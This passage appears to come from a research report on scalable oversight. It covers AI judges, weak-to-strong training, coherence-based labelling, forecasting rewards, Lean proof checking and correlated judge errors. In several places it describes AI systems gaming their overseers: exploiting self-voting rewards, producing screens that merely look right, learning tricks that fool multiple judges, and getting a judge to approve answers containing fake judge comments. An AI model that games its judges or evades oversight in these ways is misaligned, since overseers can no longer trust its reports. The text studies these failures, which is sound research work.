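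A likely reason is that a score does not show why the expert gave it. Suppose the expert gives 40 to a story that is short and has an ending that contradicts its beginning. A judge trained on that score could learn to mark down short stories, and the policy would learn to write longer ones. A comment about the contradiction makes that mistake less likely. But the experiment cannot confirm this explanation. The judge trained on scores gave its number immediately, while the other judges reasoned in writing first, so some of the benefit may come from the reasoning.

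Using AI models as the experts leaves many questions unanswered. Recovering 100% of the gain means that the policy scored as well with Claude Opus as one trained directly on its scores, not that readers would enjoy the stories. Opus 4.1 was also fairly consistent, with scores for the same story typically varying by 4 or 5 points, whereas the psychiatrists disagreed systematically about boundaries. A stand-in that learned from several people's comments might be taught contradictory things. Since Haiku 4.5 and its expert are both Claude models, they may also have had similar standards from the start, which could explain why the plain stand-in did so well on research plans.

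Even with these savings, human experts would still have a lot of work to do. The smallest fine-tuning runs began with 3,000 assessments, which would take 750 hours at 15 minutes each, and needed another 1,500 for every update. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, so the exact percentages could easily change.

### Learning on easy problems and judging hard ones

All of this depends on experts who can recognise when the policy is getting worse. If the outputs are too hard for them to judge, they cannot write useful comments or carry out the check in step 4. They may still be able to judge easier outputs reliably. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* is the hope that a model trained on those judgements will also judge harder outputs correctly.

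In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues tested whether human judgements of easy problems could help models solve harder ones. Using MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, they trained an evaluator on human annotations for levels 1 to 3, then used it to score solutions at levels 4 and 5. A 7-billion-parameter model trained against such an evaluator solved 34.0% of the problems in a standard test set. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% when the evaluator chose the best of 1,024 attempts. These scores are low by current standards, but humans provided no supervision on the hard problems.

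It is unsurprising that this can work for school mathematics, because dividing by zero is a mistake at every level of difficulty. Hard problems in other fields may involve kinds of mistakes that never occur in easy ones.

Later studies disagree about how far training on easy problems carries over to harder ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found only limited benefits on harder questions. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reported that models trained by reinforcement learning on easier problems failed to generalise upwards, while models trained on the hardest problems could still solve simple ones. By contrast, *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy cases, such as three-step plans, helped with harder cases, such as five-step plans, under every method except plain imitation of correct answers.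 The benefit mostly disappeared when the test presented the same procedure in a different form. These studies measured whether models could solve harder problems, so they are only indirect evidence about judges.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used the same probe to tell safe sequences of computer commands from sequences that download and run malware. Given one safe and one malicious sequence, the probe ranked them correctly 87% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model, and 67% with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 50% for guessing.

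The larger model's result is striking because comparing numbers has little to do with malware. It suggests that the model represents something like correctness similarly across very different tasks. However, 58% of the safe sequences included commands written by a weaker model, and none of the malicious ones did, so the probe may have partly detected who wrote the commands. In a related study, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) also remark that training on easy examples works less well in practice when the hard examples are very different from them.

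### Strong models with weak teachers

A developer could also collect people's fallible judgements on the hard cases and hope that a strong model becomes more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Burns and colleagues tested this idea in their weak-to-strong experiments by training a larger model on a small model's labels.

In his 2024 talk, Leike, who worked on those experiments, showed that larger students kept doing better on language tasks, even when trained with about 10,000 times as much computation as their teacher. On preferences, larger students did hardly any better than their teacher. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale, because people will at some point be the weak teachers. He stressed that this was an argument by analogy, since people differ from small models.

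A student can outperform its teacher if it learns the rule behind the labels and ignores the errors. Suppose a teacher mislabels 20% of a set of statements as true or false. If the errors are random, the student can't predict them for new statements, so its best strategy is to learn which statements are true. But if the teacher accepts every false statement that cites a source, the errors follow a rule too. The student can then match the labels perfectly by learning "true, or cites a source", and it will repeat the teacher's mistakes on new statements. The same problem arose with the two reward functions that agreed on every contract a lawyer could label.

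All of these methods therefore assume that the model extends the intended concept and not the labeller's mistakes. The usual reason for expecting this, explained in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), is that a strong model should already have good representations of the task from its earlier training. The labels then only have to indicate which part of its existing knowledge the developer wants it to use.

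There are theoretical reasons for doubt. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that training on weak labels does not give a *consistent* estimate, meaning one that approaches the truth as the number of labels grows. If the teacher's errors are systematic, adding more of its labels will not remove them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) raises the possibility that a teacher with the wrong goals could also pass those on, although it did not test this. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students with weak teachers and models trained on correct labels. It also cites evidence that confident errors do far more damage when new cases differ from the training cases.

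Recent work tries to detect which labels are wrong. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences, using two small Qwen models as teacher and student. Their best result was a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

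One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong. The estimate is based on how confident the teacher was, whether the strong model's own answer agrees, and whether that answer stays the same when the question is reworded. The student then trains on the corrected labels, so the method in effect relies on the student's existing knowledge wherever the teacher looks unreliable.

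A PGR of 0.97 would nearly solve the problem if it held up elsewhere, but the evidence for that is mixed. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's initial answers, which were much weaker there. When Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Calculating PGR requires correct labels, so a developer whose task is beyond every expert would have no such score to guide the search.

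### Labels that fit together

If the strong model already has the right concept, perhaps it does not need a teacher. *Unsupervised elicitation* aims to bring out what a model knows without giving it any labels for the task. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which looks for a set of labels that fit together. They measure the quality of a set $D$, which pairs each item $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, by

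$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right) - I(D)$$

The first term measures *mutual predictability*, which is high when the model assigns a high probability to each label given all the other labelled items. The second term, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked true. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

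In one of the paper's examples, the model labels four statements as true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Exactly one statement in each pair must be true. Suppose we mark honesty and correct code as more harmless, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three. The log probabilities then sum to $4 \ln 0.9 \approx -0.4$. If we instead mark honesty and cheating as more harmless, no single concept connects the labels, and the probabilities might fall to 0.3 each, for a sum of about −4.8.

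Reversing every label, so that lying and cheating are marked as more harmless, also gives a consistent set. The model can reject this set only because it has learned from human writing what "harmless" means. If this learning raises the probabilities for the correct set to 0.9 and leaves those for the reversed set at 0.6, the reversed set scores about −2.0, lower than the correct set.

Trying every possible set of labels would take too long. ICM starts with a few items, typically eight, and labels them at random. It then repeatedly picks an item, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. To avoid getting stuck with a poor set early on, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers $U$, but it does this less often as the search continues.

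Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources.

| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising correct solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Recognising true answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
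| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

The blog task comes closest to a case where people cannot produce the feedback. People got only 60% of the answers right, and training on their labels did not bring out the model's full ability. The 60% estimate comes from five annotators and 100 test items, but the difference is large.

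Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant from Claude Sonnet 4. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained with ICM labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another AI system, the production reward model for Claude Opus 4, so the comparison does not establish which assistant people would prefer.

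The kind of errors in the labels matters as well as the number. When Wen and colleagues created labels as accurate as ICM's but with random errors, models did substantially worse with them. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found the same for surveys of opinion in different countries, where ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy and correct labels to 71.2%. Coherent labels probably make it easier for a model to recognise the concept they share, which helps only if that concept is the right one.

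### When the most obvious concept is the wrong one

Wen and colleagues designed a task that ICM could not solve. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favours the sun. In the survey results, learning from ICM's labels greatly improved the model's predictions of opinions in Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and made its predictions for Brazil worse. This may be a milder version of the same problem, perhaps because the model started with less information about some countries' opinions.

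*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account that fits these cases. It argues that such methods succeed when the model's expectations before training closely approximate the process that produces the real data. It also points out that the training pipeline as a whole is not unsupervised. The model learned its concepts from text written mostly by people, so people still supply the standard indirectly.

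A more worrying failure occurs when a model represents the right concept but another is more prominent. Canavan and colleagues added a remark to school mathematics problems, telling the model that a professor had given a particular answer. The professor was right half the time. For most methods, including both unsupervised ones and the probe trained on comparing numbers, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one of the solutions mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its grammatical tense by less than 2.

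Labelling solutions by whether the professor agrees with them is coherent, so a search for coherent labels would not rule it out. For tasks beyond human ability, the corresponding concept might be what people would believe about an output, which is the concept a human simulator uses.

Canavan and colleagues clearly asked the methods to label political statements as factually correct or not, but with one exception, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Almost every method also failed to recognise questions with no correct answer, and scored political opinions with about as much confidence as mathematical solutions.

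They did not test weak-to-strong training or ICM itself, though they did test a cheaper method that produces labels about as accurate as ICM's. Some of the data was artificial, and the models date from 2024. But they could detect each of these failures only because they had correct labels to compare with. On a task that no expert can judge, a developer would have no correct labels, and would miss the failure because the model would have learned a coherent set of labels well.

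A few human judgements could help choose between coherent concepts. People know the answers to easy mathematics problems, so they can label some that the professor gets wrong, and a judge that trusts the professor will get those problems wrong too. Canavan and colleagues tried combining the two kinds of training in this way, using an unsupervised search on the hard task and labels from an easy one. The combination sometimes beat either method alone, but not reliably. The competing concepts also have to give different answers on the easy cases, and they don't on the contracts that lawyers can label correctly.

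## Evidence from outcomes, formal proofs and other models

When human labels fit two different concepts equally well, a developer needs other evidence to tell which one an AI judge has learned. Asking the judge again will not provide it. If the judge has approved a contract, the developer can wait to see how the contract turns out. If it has approved a proof, a proof-checking program may be able to confirm that the proof is valid. A different model can give a second opinion on almost anything.

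### How much people still have to supply

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods into five levels by how much people have to keep contributing during training.

| Level | What people keep supplying | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | An answer, preference or test for every task | Human comparisons in RLHF |
| L1 | Standards that a reward model or AI judge applies to many outputs | The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 |
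| L2 | Most of the tasks and environments, but not the judgements | The result of a game, or a proof checker's verdict |
| L3 | Broad goals, limits and starting conditions | A model that invents its own practice problems |
| L4 | Intentions, safety constraints and independent oversight | An idealised loop in which the policy, rewards and tasks all develop together |

The first three levels describe where rewards come from, and the last two also cover where tasks come from. An answer key belongs at L0, even though a program marks the answers, because someone has to write a new answer for each new problem. The rules of Go belong at L2 because they can determine the winner of any number of new games.

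A reward that needs less human work is not necessarily more trustworthy, and Yang and colleagues point out that their ladder does not measure reliability. L2 includes both proof checkers and rewards based on a vote among a model's own answers. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving 12 five times and 15 three times. Each 12 gets a reward of 1 and each 15 gets 0, even if the correct answer is 15. Training then makes 12 more common, so the next vote is more lopsided. Yang and colleagues cite research in which this kind of training helped at first and then collapsed, as the model learned to exploit its own votes.

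The vote cannot confirm the model's answer because its only source of information is the model. Yang and colleagues contrast such signals with *environment-grounded* ones, which depend on the result of running a program, playing out a game or submitting a proof to a checker.

### Scoring forecasts after the event

A judge's opinion that a contract is risky is hard to test. If the judge also has to state the probability that the supplier will raise its prices within a year, anyone can later compare the forecast with what happened.

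Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model on forecasts without having to wait. They used events that had already happened, but too recently for the model to have learned about them in its earlier training. The method works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers freeze a collection of news articles at some past date and generate a yes-or-no question about what will happen after it.
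2. The policy, Qwen3-32B, sees only information from before that date. It reasons in writing and states a probability $p$. It does this four times per question.
3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads later news and decides whether the event happened. It never sees the forecasts.
4. Each forecast receives a reward, and training makes the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely.

With $y = 1$ if the event happened and $y = 0$ if it did not, the reward is

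$$R = y \ln p + (1 - y) \ln(1 - p)$$

This is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the highest average reward by stating its actual probability estimate. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A forecast of 70% earns −0.61 on average, a cautious 50% earns −0.69, and an overconfident 90% earns −0.76.

Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions and tested it on later events. The table shows *Brier scores*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The last row shows the score for answering 50% every time.

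| Forecaster | 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site | 500 generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model without this training | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| 50% on every question | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The trained model beat one with seven times as many parameters on questions that people had written for another purpose. But before training, it was hardly better than answering 50% every time, and slightly worse by the scoring rule used for the reward. Some of the improvement probably came from the model becoming less overconfident. On the Metaculus questions, the typical gap between the probabilities it gave and how often the events happened fell from about 22 percentage points to 10. Turtel and colleagues did not compare it with human forecasters.

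This method still uses an AI judge, since Gemini decides what happened. But reading about an event afterwards is much easier than predicting it, so a fairly weak model may be good enough to judge. Turtel and colleagues expect Gemini's errors to act as noise, which is reasonable only if they are random. If Gemini regularly treated announced mergers as completed, for example, the policy would learn to predict announcements. The researchers also discarded questions that Gemini could not settle with high confidence, so the policy trained mostly on events that the news reports clearly.

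### Delay, rare harms and tampering

Turtel and colleagues could replay past events because their model's forecasts had no effect on them. No archive records what would happen if a client signed a contract that an AI system has just written. When people act on a model's outputs, the developer has to wait for the consequences, and by then training may have changed the policy a great deal. Clients also sign only some contracts, so nobody finds out how the rejected ones would have turned out.

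Outcomes are also a poor guide to rare harms, just as a random sample of grades is a poor way to find rare errors. If a type of contract leads to a ruinous lawsuit one time in 10,000, a developer would have to follow about 30,000 contracts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such lawsuit. Turtel and colleagues restricted forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so their model's forecasts could not go as low as 1 in 10,000. For the worst harms, developers should not wait for outcomes at all, because even one occurrence would be too many.

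A policy that can act may also interfere with the measurement. The forecasting model could not rewrite the news, but the AI system guarding the diamond could get a good result by putting a fake in front of the camera. In ZeroGUI, Yang and colleagues' method for training agents to use computer programs, an AI judge looks at screenshots to decide whether the agent completed its task. As a precaution, the judge ignores the agent's claims of success and has to reach the same verdict every time it is asked. This removes an easy way to cheat, but an agent could still produce a screen that looks right.

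Despite such problems, David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems should learn mainly from rewards based on what happens in the world. Human raters usually judge an action before anyone has seen its consequences. Training on these judgements doesn't reward a strategy for being better than the raters realise, so their understanding limits the policy's performance. Rewards based on consequences don't have this limit, which is how AlphaGo Zero could learn moves that no expert would have recommended.

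In Go, though, everyone agrees that the aim is to win. For most other tasks, someone has to choose what to measure. A health assistant rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate may recommend exercise, or it may recommend a drug that slows the heart and does the user no good. Measuring the user's heart rate is a more reliable way to check that it fell than asking any judge, but it can't show whether a lower heart rate was the right thing to reward. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count. That would help when users notice that something is wrong, but human judgement would still limit the system to some extent, because users have to recognise a bad result before they can correct the reward.

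### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematical proofs can be checked without a long wait for consequences. *Lean* is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a mathematical statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier results. It rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive the explanation around it. Lean's feedback can also guide training or revision. Yang and colleagues describe Seed Prover, a system that uses this feedback to revise its proofs repeatedly.

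The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove a theorem about every prime number greater than 2, but a mistake in translation turns it into one about every *even* prime number greater than 2. There are no such numbers, so the theorem is true whatever it claims about them, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Yang and colleagues note this limitation and add that a statement may be true even if an attempt to prove it runs out of time.

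A mistranslation is more likely if the same AI system writes both the formal statement and the proof and is rewarded when the proof is accepted, because training would then favour translations that are easy to prove. Developers can avoid this by having people write or approve the statement first. Reading a statement and its definitions usually takes much less work than checking the proof, although for research mathematics it still takes an expert.

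Even a sound formal proof may not show that the text published with it is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and a Lean version, and Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the written proof.

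Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but the Lean check is no evidence that the written argument works. A developer who wanted to reward clear and correct explanations, and relied on the Lean check to do it, would be rewarding text that nobody had checked.

### 722 manuscripts, fewer than half of them checked

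On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

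Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 700 AI mathematical works have a formal proof in Lean. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and its model had formalised all ten results.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first failures. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) attributes them to a sign error, which invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. Lean catches mistakes like a wrong sign in a crucial step, which a tired reader can easily miss.

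Few people had had time to look, so three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of a very low error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field. He said seven seemed relevant to him and only one was formally verified. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version contain errors, possibly serious ones.

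Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Knowing the number of failures would help people estimate how many of the unchecked results are wrong. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems and produces 340 correct proofs and 3,660 wrong ones. An AI judge that passes every correct proof and only 1% of the wrong ones would judge about 99% of the proofs correctly. But it would pass 377 proofs, and 37 of them would be wrong. That is about one in ten of the proofs that someone would want to publish.

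A developer training a model on such problems would have to decide how to treat the unformalised proofs. Rewarding only proofs that Lean accepts would be safer, but it would probably push the model towards areas of mathematics that are easy to formalise. To reward the others, the developer would need an AI judge or a person to assess them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without experts, and experts are slow. In late October, OpenAI claimed a result about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

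### Tests that reject correct programs

A test suite for computer code is a weaker check than Lean. It runs a program on particular inputs, so the program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. The tests can also be wrong.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems that software developers had screened for quality. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, which it had chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

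Faults like these would do harm if the tests supplied the reward in training. Suppose a test expects a function to have a certain name, but the description of the problem never mentions it. A policy that solved the problem would be rewarded only if it also guessed the name. A developer who used the same tests to assess an AI judge would mark the judge wrong for approving a correct program that used a different name.

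OpenAI looked at problems that models often failed. This is a good way to find tests that are too strict but not ones that are too lenient, because a wrong program that passes a lenient test counts as a success. A model trained against the tests would tend to exploit the lenient ones.

### How much a second judge can confirm

Many outputs cannot be checked formally and have no outcome that a developer can wait for. For these outputs, a second AI judge is the easiest source of further evidence, but it is less useful the more it shares the first judge's mistakes.

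Suppose each judge is wrong on a share $e$ of yes-or-no questions, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. This is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges are always wrong together. The share of questions on which both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\, e(1 - e)$$

If two judges are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 1% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are both wrong on $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 5.5\%$.

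| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Chance of error when they agree | Share of the first judge's errors that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 6.0% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9.3% | 9% |

A single judge has a 10% chance of being wrong. When a second judge agrees, that chance falls to about 1% if the two judges' errors are independent, but only to 6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

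In every row, a disagreement raises the chance that the first judge is wrong from 10% to 50%, whatever the correlation. This is because when two equally accurate judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one must be wrong, and either is equally likely to be. Correlated judges disagree less often, so they expose fewer errors. A developer can use disagreements to choose which outputs an expert should examine, but should be much more careful about treating agreement as confirmation.

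ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, labeled at least one of the prominent results among the 722 manuscripts "a serious hallucination". This disagreement does not show whether the result is wrong or GPT-5.6 Sol was unable to follow it, so someone still has to check the proof.

### How often models disagree about wrong answers

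Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether one model's reaction to another's answer reveals that the answer is wrong. The second model does not have to write anything. It reads the question and answer, and the researchers record the probability it gave to each successive word or part of a word. If $p_t$ is the probability it gave to the one in position $t$, and the answer has $T$ of them, its surprise is

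$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\right)$$

Cross-model perplexity is high when a second model assigns low probabilities to the words in a first model's answer. For a two-word answer with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, it is 10. If both probabilities were 0.5, it would be 2. A first model might state with high confidence that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. If the second model gave 1941 a high probability and 1942 a low one, the high perplexity would reveal a mistake that the first model's confidence would have hidden.

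Gorbett and Jana measured how often a wrong answer gets a higher score than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares surprise with two methods that take more computation. In one, the second model answers the question itself. In the other, the first model answers ten times, and the score is higher when its answers differ more in meaning. The figures are averages over pairs in which the second model was more accurate than the first by over five percentage points.

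| Task | Second model's surprise | Second model's answer differs | First model's ten answers vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Trivia with a text to consult | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Trivia from memory | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

On exam questions, the second model's surprise worked nearly as well as its own answer, and much better than asking the first model repeatedly. How much more accurate the second model was than the first made no clear difference on these questions. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the two models only need to come from different families, because they then make different confident mistakes. On trivia questions that came with a text, a better-informed second model helped. A measure of the second model's general uncertainty as it read the answer did better than surprise on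 that task, scoring 0.76.

On mathematics problems, the second model's own answer was a far better guide to whether a solution was correct than reading the solution was. This method requires a model that can solve the problem itself, so it cannot be used on problems beyond every available model. It could still help with problems that a model can solve but people cannot.

The signal failed badly for one pair of models. When Mistral 7B answered trivia questions that came with a text and Qwen 7B read its answers, Qwen's surprise scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana think a second model doesn't help when it has the same gaps in its knowledge as the first.

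These models have at most 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so the experiment does not cover the case that matters most for scalable oversight, in which a weaker model judges a stronger one.

Some evidence suggests that more capable models share more of their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found this pattern across many language models after correcting for accuracy, since accurate models often agree just because they are right.

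The finding is from 2025, and more recent models may differ. It does not establish why the errors overlap, though similar training data is an obvious possibility. If the trend has continued, agreement between two of today's best models may be weaker evidence that a verdict is right than agreement between two mediocre ones. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn that firms will be tempted to use AI to verify AI and will gain false confidence from shared blind spots. Their paper offers an economic theory of why firms might do this, but does not measure how often AI judges share mistakes.

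### When another judge adds information

Another judge adds information if its verdict changes the probability that an output is correct, given the verdicts a developer already has. A copy of an existing judge that always gives the same verdict adds nothing, however accurate it is, while a less accurate judge can add a lot if it makes different mistakes.

Suppose the first judge is wrong 10% of the time. A developer could add a second judge that is equally accurate but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's, or one that is wrong 30% of the time but independently. When the two judges agree, the chance of error is 6.0% with the equally accurate judge and 4.5% with the less accurate one. The less accurate judge also exposes 70% of the first judge's errors, compared with 45%. But it disagrees with the first judge on 34% of questions, and the first judge is right in most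 of those cases. An expert would have almost four times as many disputes to settle.

Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping, just as it does when human voters share a misleading influence. If a developer averages the verdicts of $n$ equally accurate judges whose errors all have the same correlation $\rho$, the average is as noisy as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

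independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 makes ten judges worth 5.3. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better with a few judges that differ in training data, methods or access to information than with many similar ones. Turtel and colleagues' resolver is a good example, because it has later news that the forecaster did not have.

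Training can also increase the overlap between judges' errors. If a policy earns a reward only when two judges both approve, training favors answers that fool both. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, policies trained against one AI judge learned a trick that also fooled a larger model and GPT-4.1. If a developer measures the correlation between judges' errors before training, that figure could therefore be far too low by the end. Keeping one judge out of the reward gives a fairer check, but that judge can still share a weakness with the others, as the experiment showed.

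A developer cannot work out how correlated two judges' errors are from how often the judges agree. Two judges that are each wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, agree on 91% of yes-or-no questions. So do two independent judges that are each wrong 4.7% of the time. When its judges agree, the first pair is wrong 6.0% of the time and the second about 0.2% of the time. To tell the pairs apart, the developer needs some questions with known answers. Formal proofs and resolved forecasts can supply these even where no person could have given the answer in advance. But two judges might make different mistakes about proofs and the same mistakes about contracts, so the developer should measure the correlation on questions as close as possible to the ones the judges will decide.

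## Whether one AI system can vouch for another

The hardest tasks have no known answers to test a judge against. People could instead start with an AI judge they have come to trust on easier tasks. They could use it to assess a more capable system, use that system to assess a still more capable one, and continue to levels where no person could judge anything directly.

### The argument for trust in steps

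This plan has the form of a proof by induction, in which a mathematician proves a claim for the first case and then proves that each case implies the next:

1. People can establish that a first assistant, $A_0$, is trustworthy.
2. If people have a trustworthy assistant $A_n$, its help lets them train a more capable assistant $A_{n+1}$ and establish that $A_{n+1}$ is trustworthy too.
3. Therefore every assistant in the sequence is trustworthy, however far its abilities exceed people's.

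"Trustworthy" has to cover both ability and goals, the two conditions that Bai and colleagues set for AI supervisors. It also has to cover skill at judging the next assistant's work, because an assistant can be honest and helpful in conversation and still miss a stronger model's mistakes. For the step from $A_n$ to $A_{n+1}$ to work, judging must therefore be easier than doing, or the judge must have more time, tools or copies of itself.

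Two proposals from 2018 describe how AI systems could help people evaluate the outputs of other AI systems. One is *recursive reward modelling*, proposed by Leike and others. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to draft contracts of several thousand pages. People cannot judge such drafts on their own, but they can judge a summary of one clause, or a claim that two clauses conflict. The developer trains reward models on those judgements, then uses the reward models to train two assistants, one that summarises clauses and one that finds conflicts. Lawyers judge whole drafts with the assistants' help, and the developer uses their verdicts to train a reward model for drafting. The finished drafter could then help people judge something larger, such as a merger that involves hundreds of contracts.

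In *iterated amplification*, proposed by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, assistants help people produce answers. Suppose a first model imitates the answers a lawyer would give after ten minutes' work. A lawyer then spends ten minutes splitting a harder question into ten parts and combining the model's answers to them. A second model learns to give the combined answer directly, so each of its answers represents eleven ten-minute sessions. If the second model answers the parts, the lawyer can produce answers that represent 111 sessions for a third model to imitate. An answer from the sixth model would represent 111,111 sessions, or about nine years of full-time work, although no lawyer spent more than ten minutes on a question.

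This calculation assumes that every question splits cleanly and that each model imitates its examples perfectly. Ought's experiments showed how much people can lose when they split up a question, and any error a model picks up will recur wherever the next lawyer uses that model.

### Where the first trustworthy assistant comes from

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, a forum post, objects that the argument is circular. The argument justifies trust in one system by pointing to the safety of the assistant that people used to train it, but nobody has yet shown how to build a safe assistant, so in the post's words, "we don't have the base case for the induction".

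The sequence can start with a simple model that people can check, but those checks only show how the model behaves on the questions they cover. In iterated amplification, the first model only has to imitate people, and people can check its answers to ten-minute questions. In the next step, it has to judge a model that is rewarded for winning its approval. Google DeepMind's AI judge was fairly accurate when training began, but it later approved answers that contained fake comments from a judge.

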